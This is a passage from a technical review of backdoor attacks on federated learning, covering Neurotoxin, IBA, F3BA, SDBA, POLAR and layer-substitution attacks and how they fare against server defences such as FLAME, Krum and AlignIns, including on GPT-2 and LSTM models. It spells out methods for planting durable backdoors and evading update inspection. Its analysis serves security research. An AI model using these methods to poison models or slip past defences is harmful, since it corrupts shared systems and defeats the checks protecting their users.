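Zhang and colleagues also looked for a reason in the shape of the backdoor loss, the model's error on the attacker's examples. If the loss rises steeply when the weights move, a few honest updates will ruin the backdoor. If it is flat, the weights can drift further before the backdoor stops working. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, describes this curvature. For a model $\theta$ at a low point of the loss $L$, a small shift $\delta$ in the weights gives

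$$L(\theta + \delta) \approx L(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

The largest eigenvalue of $H$ gives the curvature in the steepest direction. The trace of $H$, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, determines the average damage from random shifts. If each weight moves independently with variance $s^2$, the loss rises by about $\tfrac{1}{2}s^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$.

| Task | Attack | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | Lifespan |
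|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 899 | 2,331 | 116 |
| CIFAR-10 | Neurotoxin | 210 | 668 | 405 |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | Ordinary | 0.004 | 0.097 | 278 |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | Neurotoxin | 0.002 | 0.027 | 416 |

Neurotoxin's backdoor sat in a flatter region than the ordinary backdoor on both CIFAR-10 and Sentiment140. On CIFAR-10, the same random disturbance would raise its loss only 29% as much. That fits its longer lifespan, but the relationship is loose. The trace fell by about the same proportion on both tasks, while the lifespan rose by half on Sentiment140 and more than tripled on CIFAR-10.

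Honest updates also differ from random disturbances because they are largest on the busiest weights, which Neurotoxin avoids. A backdoor could therefore survive them even if the loss were steep in other directions. Measuring the curvature along honest updates would test the explanation more directly.

### Attacks that do stay within the least-updated weights

Some later attacks fit the loose description of Neurotoxin better than Neurotoxin does. *IBA* (2023), by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (not the group that designed FLAME), lets the attacker poison only the k% of weights with the smallest gradients. The malicious client finds these weights by training on its own clean data and averaging the results over all the rounds in which the server has selected it, so one unusual round has less influence on the choice. The weakness of this score is that it reflects only one client's data, whereas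 Neurotoxin uses the change in the global model, which reflects every client's data. With non-IID data, a weight with small gradients for the attacker may have large ones for other clients.

IBA (Irreversible Backdoor Attack) has two other main parts. One is a limit on how far the malicious model may be from the global one. Whenever training takes the model past that limit, the client pulls it back. The other is a trigger made by a second neural network, which produces a faint pattern for each image. The attacker trains this network to fool the current model before trying to plant the backdoor, so the backdoor starts from a weakness the model already has.

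The resulting backdoors weakened little after the attacker left. On CIFAR-10, IBA's success rate was 87.5% when the attacker left and 83.2% after another 250 rounds. The success rate of DBA, which splits its trigger among several clients, fell from 69.6% to 42.6%. On handwritten digits, IBA went from 99.9% to 99.1% and DBA from 99.7% to 38.6%. But the two attacks differ in their triggers and number of malicious clients as well as in which weights they change. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues tested adding the distance limit and then scaling up the update, but did not compare the attack with and without weight selection. The learned trigger could account for much of the difference.

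A more recent attack changes only the least-updated weights of a video surveillance model. *STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) simulates four agencies that jointly train a model to recognise crimes and accidents. The malicious agency relabels such incidents as normal when they happen in poor light, so the trigger is a natural feature of the scene. It then keeps only its changes to the least-updated 5% to 25% of weights and multiplies them by 1.5.

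This backdoor was weak but slow to disappear. After the attack ended, its success rate exceeded 50% in at most ten rounds of any configuration, so its lifespan was very short by Neurotoxin's standard. It exceeded 25% in 272 to 387 rounds. These counts are totals, and the rounds were not necessarily consecutive. Some of the 25% may also be ordinary error, since a clean model would miss some incidents in the dark too.

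Kaur and colleagues did not test an unmasked version, so the experiment cannot show what selecting weights added. Selection may have helped attackers that took part only occasionally. With plain averaging, their success rate was above 25% for 382 rounds when they used the quietest 5% of weights, and for 293 rounds when they used the quietest 25%. Attackers that took part continuously showed no such pattern. The set-up also favours the attacker, which is one of only four clients and holds 38% of the training videos.

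### Unimportant weights may be busy ones

F3BA, the Focused-Flip Federated Backdoor Attack, selects weights by importance. Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, score each weight by multiplying its latest change by its current value:

$$S = (w_t - w_{t-1}) \times w_t$$

In each layer, the attacker selects the lowest-scoring weights, usually the bottom 1% in convolutional layers and the bottom 0.1% in fully connected ones. The attacker reverses their signs wherever that makes the network respond more strongly to the trigger, and also adjusts the trigger to suit the altered weights.

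A weight with a low score can still be large and changing quickly. Suppose one weight has just fallen from 0.6 to 0.5, another has risen from 0.4 to 0.5, and a third has stayed at 0.01. Their scores are −0.05, +0.05 and 0, so the attacker picks the first. The reasoning is that this weight matters little to the model because training is pushing it towards zero. Fang and Chen acknowledge that the default score tends to select weights with the largest values or updates. Reversing the sign of such a weight also changes it a lot, by 1.0 if it goes from 0.5 to −0.5.

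They offer a second score that ignores the sign of the product. It would select the third weight in the example, which is small and stable. The attacker needs this version against Bulyan, an aggregation rule that discards extreme values for each weight. "Least important" can therefore mean nearly opposite things within the same attack, depending on the server's defence.

Whichever score it uses, the attacker then trains the whole model on clean and triggered examples, both to tie the trigger to the desired answer and to make the update look less odd. The finished update is not confined to the selected weights. An ablation, in which Fang and Chen added the parts of the attack one at a time, shows how much the sign changes contribute. The server in this test clips the global model and adds noise, and the figures are backdoor success rates after 50 rounds:

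| Dataset | Training only | Plus sign changes | Plus adjusted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.0% | 88.9% | 99.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50.8% | 71.4% | 98.8% |

Changing signs helped a lot on one dataset and very little on the other, and adjusting the trigger helped more on both. Fang and Chen did not try reversing the same number of randomly chosen weights, so the table shows the benefit of changing signs but not whether choosing unimportant weights matters. The success rates were measured during the attack, so they don't show how long the backdoor lasts afterward.

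### Choosing layers first

*SDBA* (Choe, Park and colleagues, 2024) combines two ideas that are often conflated. The attacker first chooses the layers where a backdoor works best, then masks the most heavily updated weights within them. To find these layers, the attacker plants the backdoor in one type of layer at a time and measures how well it works and how long it lasts. This approach follows Zhuang and colleagues' work on backdoor-critical layers, and selects layers because they matter to the backdoor rather than because honest clients rarely update them.

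One of the models is an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word and carries forward a summary of what it has read. The layer that takes in each new word was the best place to plant a backdoor, but the backdoor soon faded. Planting it in the layer that carries the summary forward often had no effect. A backdoor planted in both layers lasted longer than one planted in either alone. Masking 80% of the weights worked best in the layer that takes in words, while any masking in the layer that carries the summary made the backdoor less durable. Perhaps the attacker can leave so many weights alone in one layer because it can change every weight in the other.

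In GPT-2 the best target was the first part of the feed-forward blocks, which earlier research had described as a kind of memory for patterns in the input. Masking did not help, and the most durable attack changed every weight in the chosen layers. At a 50% threshold, the backdoor lasted 355 rounds with the ordinary attack, 391 with Neurotoxin and 565 with SDBA. Avoiding busy weights across the whole network therefore added 36 rounds, while choosing the right layers without avoiding busy weights added 210. This comparison separates the two ideas more clearly than any other in these papers, and it shows that the benefit in GPT-2 came from the choice of layers.

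In the LSTM, the corresponding lifespans were 36, 118 and 166 rounds, but at a threshold of only 3%. Neurotoxin's original figures used a threshold of 50%, so the two sets are not comparable. Choe and colleagues also define lifespan inconsistently, counting from the first round of the attack in their formula but from its end in their discussion. Because the attack lasted 100 rounds, a lifespan of 36 makes sense only if counted from the end.

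### Later tests and longer-lasting rivals

Neurotoxin needs time to work. *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on CIFAR-10 with a 50-round attack in which the server picked ten of 100 clients each round, so a single malicious client would take part about five times on average. Under plain averaging, that client's backdoor succeeded on 0.76% of triggered images over the ten rounds after the attack, compared with 63.5% when there were ten malicious clients. Qin and colleagues attribute the poor result to the short attack, and report that longer attacks gave results similar to those in the original Neurotoxin paper, where even the weakest attacker contributed 40 updates. The mask may add to the problem, since Zhang and colleagues themselves expected it to slow the attacker's training.

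Other recent attacks focus on the trigger, or on how the model represents it, rather than on the choice of weights. In the same test, Qin and colleagues' attack reached 100% success with one malicious client, using a trigger optimised against several simulated versions of honest training. Under some aggregation rules, the success rate stayed close to 100% for 2,000 rounds. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports a similar contrast on non-IID CIFAR-10 data with FLAME as the defence. After the malicious clients left at 400 rounds, Neurotoxin's backdoor gradually declined, while one with an optimised trigger remained strong.

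*SPA* (2025) presents an attack that aligns the model's internal representation of triggered images with that of the target class. Without any defence, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds after three malicious clients had attacked for 100 rounds. If training on honest clients' data doesn't push the two representations apart, it is unlikely to erase the backdoor, whichever weights hold it.

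These comparisons come from researchers presenting their own attacks, and the number of malicious clients, the length of the attack and the success threshold all vary. *BackFed* (2025), which presents a set of standardised tests, says such differences had made fair comparisons difficult. Still, other methods can clearly make a backdoor last, and avoiding busy weights is probably not the most effective one.

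### A durable backdoor is not necessarily a stealthy one

The best-supported benefit of avoiding frequently updated weights is durability. After explaining why Neurotoxin's backdoors last, *FedSurrogate* also calls the attack stealthier than those that change all the weights, but durability does not imply stealth. A backdoor's lifespan is measured from when the attacker stops sending updates, after which the server has no malicious updates to inspect. A backdoor could therefore last 1,000 rounds even if every update that built it looked abnormal, as long as the server accepted them.

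Zhang and colleagues used norm clipping throughout, which rejects no updates, and tried only a few other defences. Kaur and colleagues call an attack stealthy if it lowers the model's accuracy on clean data by less than 5%. Their servers combined updates with FedAvg or FedProx, neither of which screens updates. FedProx is a variant of FedAvg that penalises clients' models for moving far from the global model.

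## Do attacks on rarely updated weights escape inspection?

The papers that introduced Neurotoxin and IBA each tested their attack against defences, but neither tested whether the choice of weights helps an update get past the server. Later studies have tested Neurotoxin against more than a dozen defences, with widely varying results.

### What Neurotoxin's first tests covered

Zhang and colleagues tested Neurotoxin against norm clipping, random noise, a detector and SparseFed. They set the clipping limit as low as they could without slowing normal training. SparseFed, which applies only the largest coordinates of the combined update, weakened Neurotoxin but did not stop it. They did not test Neurotoxin against Krum, the median or other common rules that discount outliers. They explained that earlier backdoor attacks had already beaten these rules and that the rules take a lot of computation.

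The first reason is weak because masking changes the update. An attack that passes Krum when it can change every weight may fail when it cannot change the weights that are updated most. Zhang and colleagues also said that Neurotoxin may not work if the underlying attack cannot plant a backdoor for even one round.

Noise shortened the life of Neurotoxin's backdoor from 70 rounds to 41, a proportionately larger drop than the ordinary backdoor's, from 17 to 13. It did this without detecting either backdoor. The difference can be roughly explained if damage builds up steadily and a backdoor fails when the damage reaches a fixed total. The ordinary backdoor then suffers 5.9% of that total per round without noise and 7.7% with it, while Neurotoxin's suffers 1.4% and 2.4%. Noise adds between one and two percentage points in both cases, which is a much larger increase relative to Neurotoxin's low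 starting rate.

The detector uses a neural network to compress and reconstruct each update, and treats those with large reconstruction errors as unusual. On handwritten digits, Neurotoxin's updates had low errors and the attack successfully planted the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the attacker training on plausible real data rather than on images with an artificial pattern. This explanation doesn't depend on which weights the attacker changed, so an attacker training on the same data without a mask should also have evaded the detector.

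### How much of IBA's stealth comes from its weights?

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues tested IBA against six defences, with one malicious client taking part every tenth round. They first used only IBA's learned trigger, then also limited the malicious model's distance from the global model, and finally scaled up the update as well. One defence, RFA, replaces the average of the updates with their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Another, FoolsGold, gives less weight to clients whose updates closely resemble each other, on the theory that colluding attackers send similar updates.

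The table gives backdoor success rates on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Learned trigger alone | With distance limit | With limit and scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 83.8% | 97.8% |
| Norm clipping | 95.1% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| RFA | 98.0% | 96.7% | 98.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 79.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Krum | 27.1% | 50.3% | 66.0% |
| FoolsGold | 76.5% | 76.8% | 84.4% |
| Robust learning rate | 63.9% | 65.1% | 47.1% |

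The distance limit helped the attack most against Krum and Multi-Krum, the two rules that select updates by distance. On handwritten digits, the limit raised the success rate under Krum from 14.1% to 87.5%, but scaling the update lowered it to 17.3%. No version of the attack in the table isolates the effect of weight selection. According to the paper, the distance limit gets the attack past defences and the choice of weights makes the backdoor last.

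Much of the rest may come from the trigger. *BackFed* tests IBA as a learned-trigger attack, and its description of IBA does not mention weight selection. Ten of the 100 clients were malicious, and the data was non-IID. On CIFAR-10, the trigger fooled the model up to 60% of the time before the attacker had poisoned anything. After poisoning began, the success rate reached 100% under Krum, RFA, FoolsGold and norm clipping, and 60.8% under the robust learning rate.

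Such a trigger can succeed even when the server removes most of the malicious updates. *BackFed* gave its Multi-Krum server the number of malicious clients to expect in each round. The server removed 82% of IBA's malicious updates and 83% of those from an attack with a fixed pixel pattern, yet IBA's backdoor succeeded 100% of the time and the fixed-pattern backdoor only 12.2%. A high success rate is therefore poor evidence that IBA's updates escaped detection.

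In other conditions, IBA's updates mostly went undetected. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided among clients by writer, Multi-Krum caught 0.2% of IBA's updates and 26.3% of the fixed-pattern attack's. FLAME caught 1.3% and 69.4%. Perhaps a model that already partly responds to a trigger needs less change, which would make the update harder to detect. Whatever the reason, IBA does not seem to need weight selection to avoid detection.

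### Neurotoxin beside an ordinary backdoor

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) comes closest to a controlled test of Neurotoxin. It compares Neurotoxin with an ordinary backdoor attack that uses the same plus-shaped trigger. All 20 clients took part in every round, and four were malicious. Its version of Neurotoxin avoids the most heavily updated 25% of weights, much more than the 1% to 5% that worked best for Zhang and colleagues.

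Each cell shows the ordinary attack's success rate, followed by Neurotoxin's, with half of the malicious clients' data poisoned. Multi-Metrics combines two measures of distance with one of angle, and AlignIns is Xu and colleagues' own defence.

| Server's rule | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID | CIFAR-100, IID | CIFAR-100, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 68% / 79% | 86% / 77% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |
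| Multi-Krum | 97% / 89% | 96% / 1% | 2% / 100% | 2% / 99% |
| RFA | 90% / 96% | 97% / 22% | 1% / 90% | 1% / 9% |
| Multi-Metrics | 94% / 84% | 96% / 99% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 100% |
| FoolsGold | 69% / 3% | 83% / 1% | 99% / 6% | 100% / 11% |
| Robust learning rate | 2% / 4% | 1% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 99% / 16% |
| AlignIns | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% | 1% / 1% | 1% / 1% |

Against Multi-Krum, masking turned a failed attack into a nearly perfect one on CIFAR-100 and did the opposite on non-IID CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues do not explain the reversal. The poisoned share of the data mattered as much as the mask. Lowering it from 50% to 30% raised the ordinary attack's success rate against Multi-Krum on non-IID CIFAR-100 from 2% to 99%. No single result is strong evidence, because the results vary this much and each setting has only one figure.

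FoolsGold's results are more consistent. It stopped Neurotoxin in all four columns and the ordinary attack in none. FoolsGold penalises similar updates, and Xu and colleagues argue that the mask malicious clients share to avoid frequently updated weights makes their updates more alike, and so easier to catch.

The robust learning rate also did much better against Neurotoxin on CIFAR-100, possibly because honest votes are nearly random on weights that honest training barely moves, so four malicious votes out of 20 rarely produce a clear majority. An ordinary backdoor can also use weights on which many honest clients happen to vote the same way as the attackers. However, even with no attacker present, the defence lowered main-task accuracy on non-IID CIFAR-100 from 63% to 36%.

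### How AlignIns inspects updates

AlignIns gives each update two scores. The first is the cosine of the angle between the update and the current global model:

$$\omega_k = \frac{\langle \Delta_k,\ w_t\rangle}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert\,\lVert w_t\rVert}$$

For the second score, the server finds the majority sign on each weight, meaning whether more clients would raise or lower it. For each update, it then takes the 30% of weights that the update changes most and calculates the share on which the update's sign matches the majority. The server drops any update that is more than one standard deviation from the median on either score, clips the others to their median length and averages them.

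The sign test seems well suited to catching Neurotoxin. If the attacker can't change the most heavily updated quarter of the weights, its largest changes must fall on less updated ones, where honest clients' updates have no strong majority sign for it to match.

Inspection alone was not enough when data differed between clients. On non-IID CIFAR-10, the ordinary attack had a success rate of 78% against the angle test alone, 94% against the sign test alone and 47% against both. The rate fell to 2% only when Xu and colleagues added the clipping step.

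AlignIns was also tested against F3BA, which reverses the signs of weights it scores as unimportant and adjusts its trigger to match. On non-IID CIFAR-10, F3BA succeeded 93% of the time under both plain averaging and the robust learning rate, 9% under Bulyan and 2% under AlignIns. With more sharply skewed data, its success rate rose to 61% under Bulyan and 5% under AlignIns. Choosing unimportant weights evidently did not hide F3BA from a server that checks the direction of updates.

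### Seven defences on four datasets

*FedSurrogate* proposes a defence that examines selected layers. It also reports how seven existing defences performed against Neurotoxin and an ordinary backdoor. As before, there were 20 clients, four of them malicious. The table shows results for non-IID CIFAR-10, and its last two columns give acceptance rates during the Neurotoxin attack.

| Defence | Ordinary attack's success | Neurotoxin's success | Malicious acceptance | Benign acceptance |
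|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 68.1% |
| FoolsGold | 70.4% | 1.5% | 0.7% | 67.5% |
| Snowball | 5.0% | 9.8% | 0.0% | 12.4% |
| AlignIns | 87.8% | 93.2% | 69.5% | 58.1% |
| FLShield | 99.7% | 99.6% | 88.0% | 93.5% |
| SPMC | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 92.8% |
| FedGrad | 0.9% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 2.0% |

FoolsGold reduces clients' aggregation weights instead of rejecting clients, so its acceptance rates count clients that keep at least half their weight. Snowball stopped the attack by rejecting nearly every client, which left main-task accuracy at 34%.

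FedGrad, which compares the gradients of the final layer, is the only defence in the table that stopped the ordinary attack but failed against Neurotoxin. It accepted 99% of the malicious updates and only 2% of the honest ones, so it could tell the two groups apart but kept the wrong one. Its failure therefore does not mean that Neurotoxin's updates looked honest.

A defence that stopped one of the two attacks usually stopped the other. Across all four non-IID datasets, the attacks' success rates were within eight percentage points of each other in 22 of the 28 pairings of a defence with a dataset. Neurotoxin did far better in four pairings, three with FedGrad and one with FLShield, which tests updates on data held by trusted participants. It did far worse in two, against FoolsGold on CIFAR-10 and against AlignIns on handwritten digits.

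FLAME stopped Neurotoxin on every dataset, though it also discarded about a third of honest updates. Geometry suggests why a test of angles might work. If the masked weights hold a share $\rho$ of an honest update's squared length, an update with zeros on those weights satisfies

$$\cos(\Delta_{\text{malicious}},\ \Delta_{\text{honest}}) \le \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

If that share were 90%, for example, the angle between the two updates would be at least 71 degrees, however carefully the attacker trained. The malicious update would stand out only if the angles between honest updates were smaller, which may not be the case with non-IID data.

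### Where the studies disagree

The results for AlignIns conflict. On non-IID CIFAR-10 with 20% of clients malicious, Neurotoxin succeeded 2% to 3% of the time in Xu and colleagues' tests and 93% in *FedSurrogate*'s. Both studies used 20 clients and the same data-skew setting. They differed in the network, the trigger and the length of training, and *FedSurrogate*'s malicious clients made five passes over their data per round while honest ones made two. Neurotoxin's weight selection can't explain the conflict, because the ordinary attack also beat AlignIns in *FedSurrogate*'s tests. With IID data, AlignIns stopped both attacks in both studies.

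Results for FLAME conflict in a similar way. It caught over 99% of ordinary malicious updates on CIFAR-10 in *FedSurrogate*'s tests, but only 11.5% of the fixed-pattern attack's updates in *BackFed*'s. In *FedSurrogate*, four malicious clients took part in every round, while in *BackFed* the server picked ten of 100 clients at random, so on average one was malicious. The number of malicious clients per round can't fully explain the gap, because Zhuang and colleagues also used ten of 100 clients per round and found that FLAME let through less than 6% of ordinary malicious updates. *BackFed*'s attacks began only after 2,000 rounds of clean training, and the paper lists poor tuning of FLAME's clustering as a possible source of error.

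An older comparison also favours FLAME. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack Against Federated Learning Through Frequency Domain*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested their own attack, Chironex, against Neurotoxin and other existing attacks, with 1% of 1,000 clients malicious and IID data. FLAME missed about 80% of Chironex's updates on two simple image datasets and nearly 60% on CIFAR-10. These rates were roughly four to eight times those for the existing attacks, so FLAME must have caught most of the existing attacks' updates. Chironex imitates honest updates rather than targeting rarely updated weights. Its attacker trains an honest model for reference, penalises distance from it, and shrinks the weights of the neurons that contribute most to the backdoor. Resembling an honest update seems to have helped far more than avoiding frequently updated weights did.

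*BackFed* reports how long Neurotoxin's backdoor lasts under plain averaging, but not how the attack performs under inspection. The backdoor's durability depended on whether the malicious clients shared the same training data. The paper's explanation is that malicious clients with different data get different masks, so together they change more of the weights that honest clients use. In the original algorithm, however, every client gets the same mask, because the mask comes from the last change in the global model. The explanation therefore fits only if clients compute their masks from their own data.

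### Does any experiment vary only the choice of weights?

Xu and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison, because their two attacks share a trigger, a dataset and a number of malicious clients. But masking also changes how easily the model learns the backdoor. Under plain averaging, which does not inspect updates, Neurotoxin's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 12 points higher than the ordinary attack's with IID data and 10 points lower with non-IID data. The same effect may explain some of the differences under other aggregation rules, and the paper does not report the acceptance rates needed to distinguish it from escaping inspection.

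Their comparison also changes both which weights the attacker may use and how many. Blocking any quarter of the weights would tend to shorten the update and make the malicious clients' updates more alike. To isolate the effect of which weights are blocked, researchers would have to block the same number in each of three runs: the most updated weights, a random selection, and the least updated. They would also have to keep the updates the same length and record how many the server accepts. None of these studies did that. They show that masking sometimes changes the outcome, in either direction, but not that attacks on rarely updated weights escape inspection more often than attacks on randomly chosen ones.

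## Which layers carry a backdoor, and are they the little-used ones?

Neurotoxin's attacker chooses weights by how much honest training changes them. Another approach, which Choe and colleagues' attack also uses, is to find the layers the backdoor depends on and poison only those.

### Layer substitution analysis

Zhuang and colleagues call a layer backdoor-critical if the backdoor weakens without it and if moving it into an honest model helps to create the backdoor there. A malicious client can look for such layers on its own machine, using its own data and the global model it has just received. The search, called layer substitution analysis, has three steps:

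1. The client trains the global model on clean data until it stops improving, which gives an honest copy. It then trains that copy further on poisoned data, which gives a malicious copy.
2. The client replaces one layer of the malicious copy with the same layer from the honest copy and measures how far the backdoor success rate falls. It repeats this for every layer, restoring the previous one each time, and ranks the layers by the size of the fall.
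3. The client starts again from the honest copy and moves malicious layers into it, highest-ranked first, until the backdoor succeeds nearly as often as it does in the malicious copy.

If BSR stands for the backdoor success rate, the score for layer $l$ in the second step is

$$\Delta \mathrm{BSR}_{b2m(l)} = \mathrm{BSR}_{malicious} - \mathrm{BSR}_{b2m(l)}$$

where $b2m(l)$ is the malicious copy with an honest layer $l$. The third step stops at the first set of layers $L^*$ for which

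$$\mathrm{BSR}_{m2b(L^*)} \ge \tau \, \mathrm{BSR}_{malicious}$$

where $m2b(L^*)$ is the honest copy with those malicious layers moved in, and $\tau$ is a fraction, 0.95 in most of the experiments.

In an invented example, a network has four layers and the malicious copy's backdoor succeeds 96% of the time, so the target is about 91%. Replacing layer A lowers success to 20%, replacing B lowers it to 70%, and replacing C or D makes almost no difference. The client moves A into the honest copy and gets 60%, then adds B and gets 93%. This is above the target, so the client stops and identifies A and B as the critical layers.

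The second step tests whether the backdoor needs each layer, and the third tests whether the chosen layers are enough. The second step can miss redundant layers. If C and D each carried a complete backdoor, replacing either one would leave the other working, so both would rank near the bottom.

Zhuang and colleagues introduce the idea with a small five-layer image classifier trained on pictures of clothing. When they replaced single layers of the malicious copy with the honest copy's, the backdoor stopped working only when they replaced the first fully connected layer, in which every neuron receives every output of the layer before. Putting the malicious version of that layer into the honest copy was enough to make the backdoor work there, while putting in all the other malicious layers together was not.

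However, "a few layers" can mean almost the whole model or a tiny fraction of it. Going by the layer sizes in the paper, this one layer holds about 98% of the classifier's weights, whereas the final layer of ResNet18 holds about 5,000 of some 11 million.

### A critical layer can be a busy one

Both measurements in the analysis use only images with the trigger. The client doesn't measure how much a layer matters for ordinary images, so a little-used layer and a heavily used one would get the same score if they mattered equally to the backdoor.

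The critical layers include some that ordinary data always uses. In the five-layer classifier, one is the first fully connected layer, which processes every picture of a shirt or a shoe. In ResNet18, Zhuang and colleagues' analysis identified the final layer as critical for all three trigger shapes they tried, and that layer computes the score of every class for every image.

A backdoor could still occupy rarely active units within a heavily used layer, like the dormant neurons that Liu and colleagues found. Layer substitution cannot confirm or rule this out, because it replaces whole layers.

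### Poisoning layers that the backdoor doesn't need

Zhuang and colleagues' attack normally poisons the critical layers. To test the idea of hiding in unimportant layers, they ran a control in which malicious clients instead poisoned the same number of randomly chosen non-critical layers. The server used FLAME, and the data was IID.

| Model | Layers poisoned | Malicious acceptance | Backdoor success |
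|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Critical | 100% | 83.86% |
| VGG19 | Non-critical | 98.5% | 3.36% |
| ResNet18 | Critical | 100% | 89.9% |
| ResNet18 | Non-critical | 98.5% | 46.48% |

FLAME accepted nearly all the updates whether the attacker chose critical or non-critical layers, but no more than 17% of those from an ordinary attack on the whole model. The choice of layers did, however, greatly affect whether the backdoor worked. In VGG19, the attack on non-critical layers got past the server, but its success rate was only 3.36%, which is below the rate for random guessing.

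An attacker therefore gains little by hiding a backdoor in layers that don't matter. Updates to those layers are hard to detect, but so are updates to the layers that do matter, where the backdoor works much better. The updates seem to have been accepted because the attacker confined the backdoor to a few layers, and filling the other layers with an estimate of the honest average helped.

The control is limited because "non-critical" here means unimportant to the backdoor, and such layers may still matter for classifying ordinary images. Zhuang and colleagues did not test the little-used idea itself, which would require ranking layers by how much main-task accuracy falls when each is reset, poisoning the layers with the smallest drops, and comparing the results with those from randomly chosen layers.

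The ResNet18 result also shows that layers can be critical to different degrees. Layers that the analysis had not identified as critical still produced a backdoor that worked almost half the time. In another test, the attack kept a high success rate after the researchers randomly removed 60% of the critical layers from the attacker's list. This seems to conflict with the five-layer example, where losing one layer made the attack fail. The results may differ because a federated attack lasts many rounds. If the random removals differ from round to round, the attacker eventually poisons most of the critical layers anyway.

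### Do the critical layers stay the same?

Searching for critical layers takes time because the client has to test the model again after every replacement, so an attacker would prefer to search once and reuse the result. In Zhuang and colleagues' tests on ResNet18 with IID data and plain averaging, the backdoor succeeded only 37.9% of the time when the attacker kept using the layers it had found in the first round. It succeeded about 95% of the time in their main test, where the attacker searched every round. Plain averaging doesn't reject any updates, so the drop came from poisoning less suitable layers rather than from detection.

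The first round may be an especially bad time to search for the layers that carry the backdoor, because the global model has learned very little by then. But in later rounds, once the attack begins to work, the global model contains part of the backdoor, and so does the "honest" copy that the client trains from it. Replacing a malicious layer with one from that copy then removes less of the backdoor than it should.

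Researchers disagree about how much the critical layers change. Zhuang and colleagues describe the sets as varying but similar from round to round. Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning*, found them generally consistent, since searching less often did not significantly weaken their attack on ResNet18. This doesn't contradict the 37.9% result, because searching every few rounds lets an attacker correct a poor first choice, which is impossible after a single search. By contrast, when Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran Zhuang and colleagues' attack in *POLAR*, it chose many different layers, and the number it chose fluctuated considerably.

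The layers that carry a backdoor evidently don't carry all of it by themselves, because layers depend on one another. A malicious layer learns to work with the outputs of the malicious layers before it, but it receives slightly different ones when transplanted into an honest model. Foroughi and colleagues therefore add a step in which the attacker freezes the honest layers and briefly retrains the transplanted ones on poisoned data. With ResNet18 and plain averaging, their backdoor succeeded 96.7% of the time, compared with 84.8% for Zhuang and colleagues' attack in the same tests.

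### Learning the choice by trial and error

Yu and colleagues object that layer substitution ranks layers one at a time and so does not account for how they work together. Testing every combination of layers would solve this, but a network with $N$ layers has $2^N$ combinations. Zhuang and colleagues count each group of weights and each group of biases (constants added to a neuron's sum) as a layer, so ResNet18 has 62 layers and more than four quintillion combinations.

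POLAR, short for policy-based layerwise reinforcement learning, searches these combinations by trial and error. The malicious client trains an honest and a malicious copy, as before, and gives each layer a probability of being chosen. It draws a batch of random selections, builds an honest model with the selected malicious layers for each one, and measures how well the backdoor works. The reward for selection $S$ is

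$$r(S) = \mathrm{BSR}(S) - \mathrm{BSR}_{malicious}$$

This will usually be negative, because a partly malicious model rarely outperforms a fully malicious one, so the client learns which selections come closest. It adjusts the probabilities to favour them, repeats the process several times, and poisons the layers whose probability is then above a threshold. The next round starts from these probabilities.

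The reward alone would favour poisoning as many layers as possible. Yu and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\lambda \sum_{l=1}^{N} \log p_l$$

Here $p_l$ is the probability of choosing layer $l$, and a larger $\lambda$ pushes all the probabilities down harder. The penalty is the same for every layer, whatever its size. In ResNet18, adding the final layer, with 5,000 weights, raises the penalty as much as adding a convolutional layer with more than two million. The penalty also doesn't depend on how unusual the change would look to the server, and neither the reward nor the penalty measures how much the model uses a layer for ordinary images.

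Yu and colleagues used non-IID data to compare POLAR with Zhuang and colleagues' attack. The table gives the average backdoor success rate over the last ten rounds for some of their tests. The CNN is the five-layer clothing classifier.

| Model and server's rule | Layer substitution | POLAR |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, plain averaging | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| ResNet18, FLAME | 93.0% | 92.7% |
| ResNet18, robust learning rate | 80.6% | 90.6% |
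| VGG19, plain averaging | 89.4% | 91.4% |
| VGG19, FLAME | 59.6% | 75.8% |
| VGG19, Multi-Krum | 41.5% | 83.4% |
| CNN, plain averaging | 80.7% | 94.8% |
| CNN, Multi-Krum | 77.9% | 76.7% |
| CNN, robust learning rate | 0.0% | 11.6% |

In the two larger models, the methods worked about equally well when the server simply averaged the updates. POLAR did better mostly when the server used a defence, though not with every defence. With Multi-Krum, the server accepted 49% of POLAR's updates to VGG19 and 39% of the older attack's. For ResNet18, it accepted 75% of POLAR's and 68% of the older attack's.

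The biggest gap in the table, 42 percentage points for VGG19 under Multi-Krum, depends heavily on how well the older attack was run. Zhuang and colleagues reported 75.9% for that combination, but Foroughi and colleagues got 56.8% when they reran it. POLAR's lead over the original figure would be less than eight points.

Changing the strength of the penalty produced a more informative result. These tests used ResNet18 with the robust learning rate:

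| Penalty weight | Layers chosen | Average backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 76.2% |
| 5 | 8 | 85.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 90.6% |
| 20 | 5 | 37.8% |

Yu and colleagues attribute the collapse in the last row to a penalty that restricts the attack too much. But the attacker poisoned five layers in each of the last two rows, so the number of layers can't fully explain the collapse. The stronger penalty probably led the attacker to poison the wrong five layers, much as in the random control.

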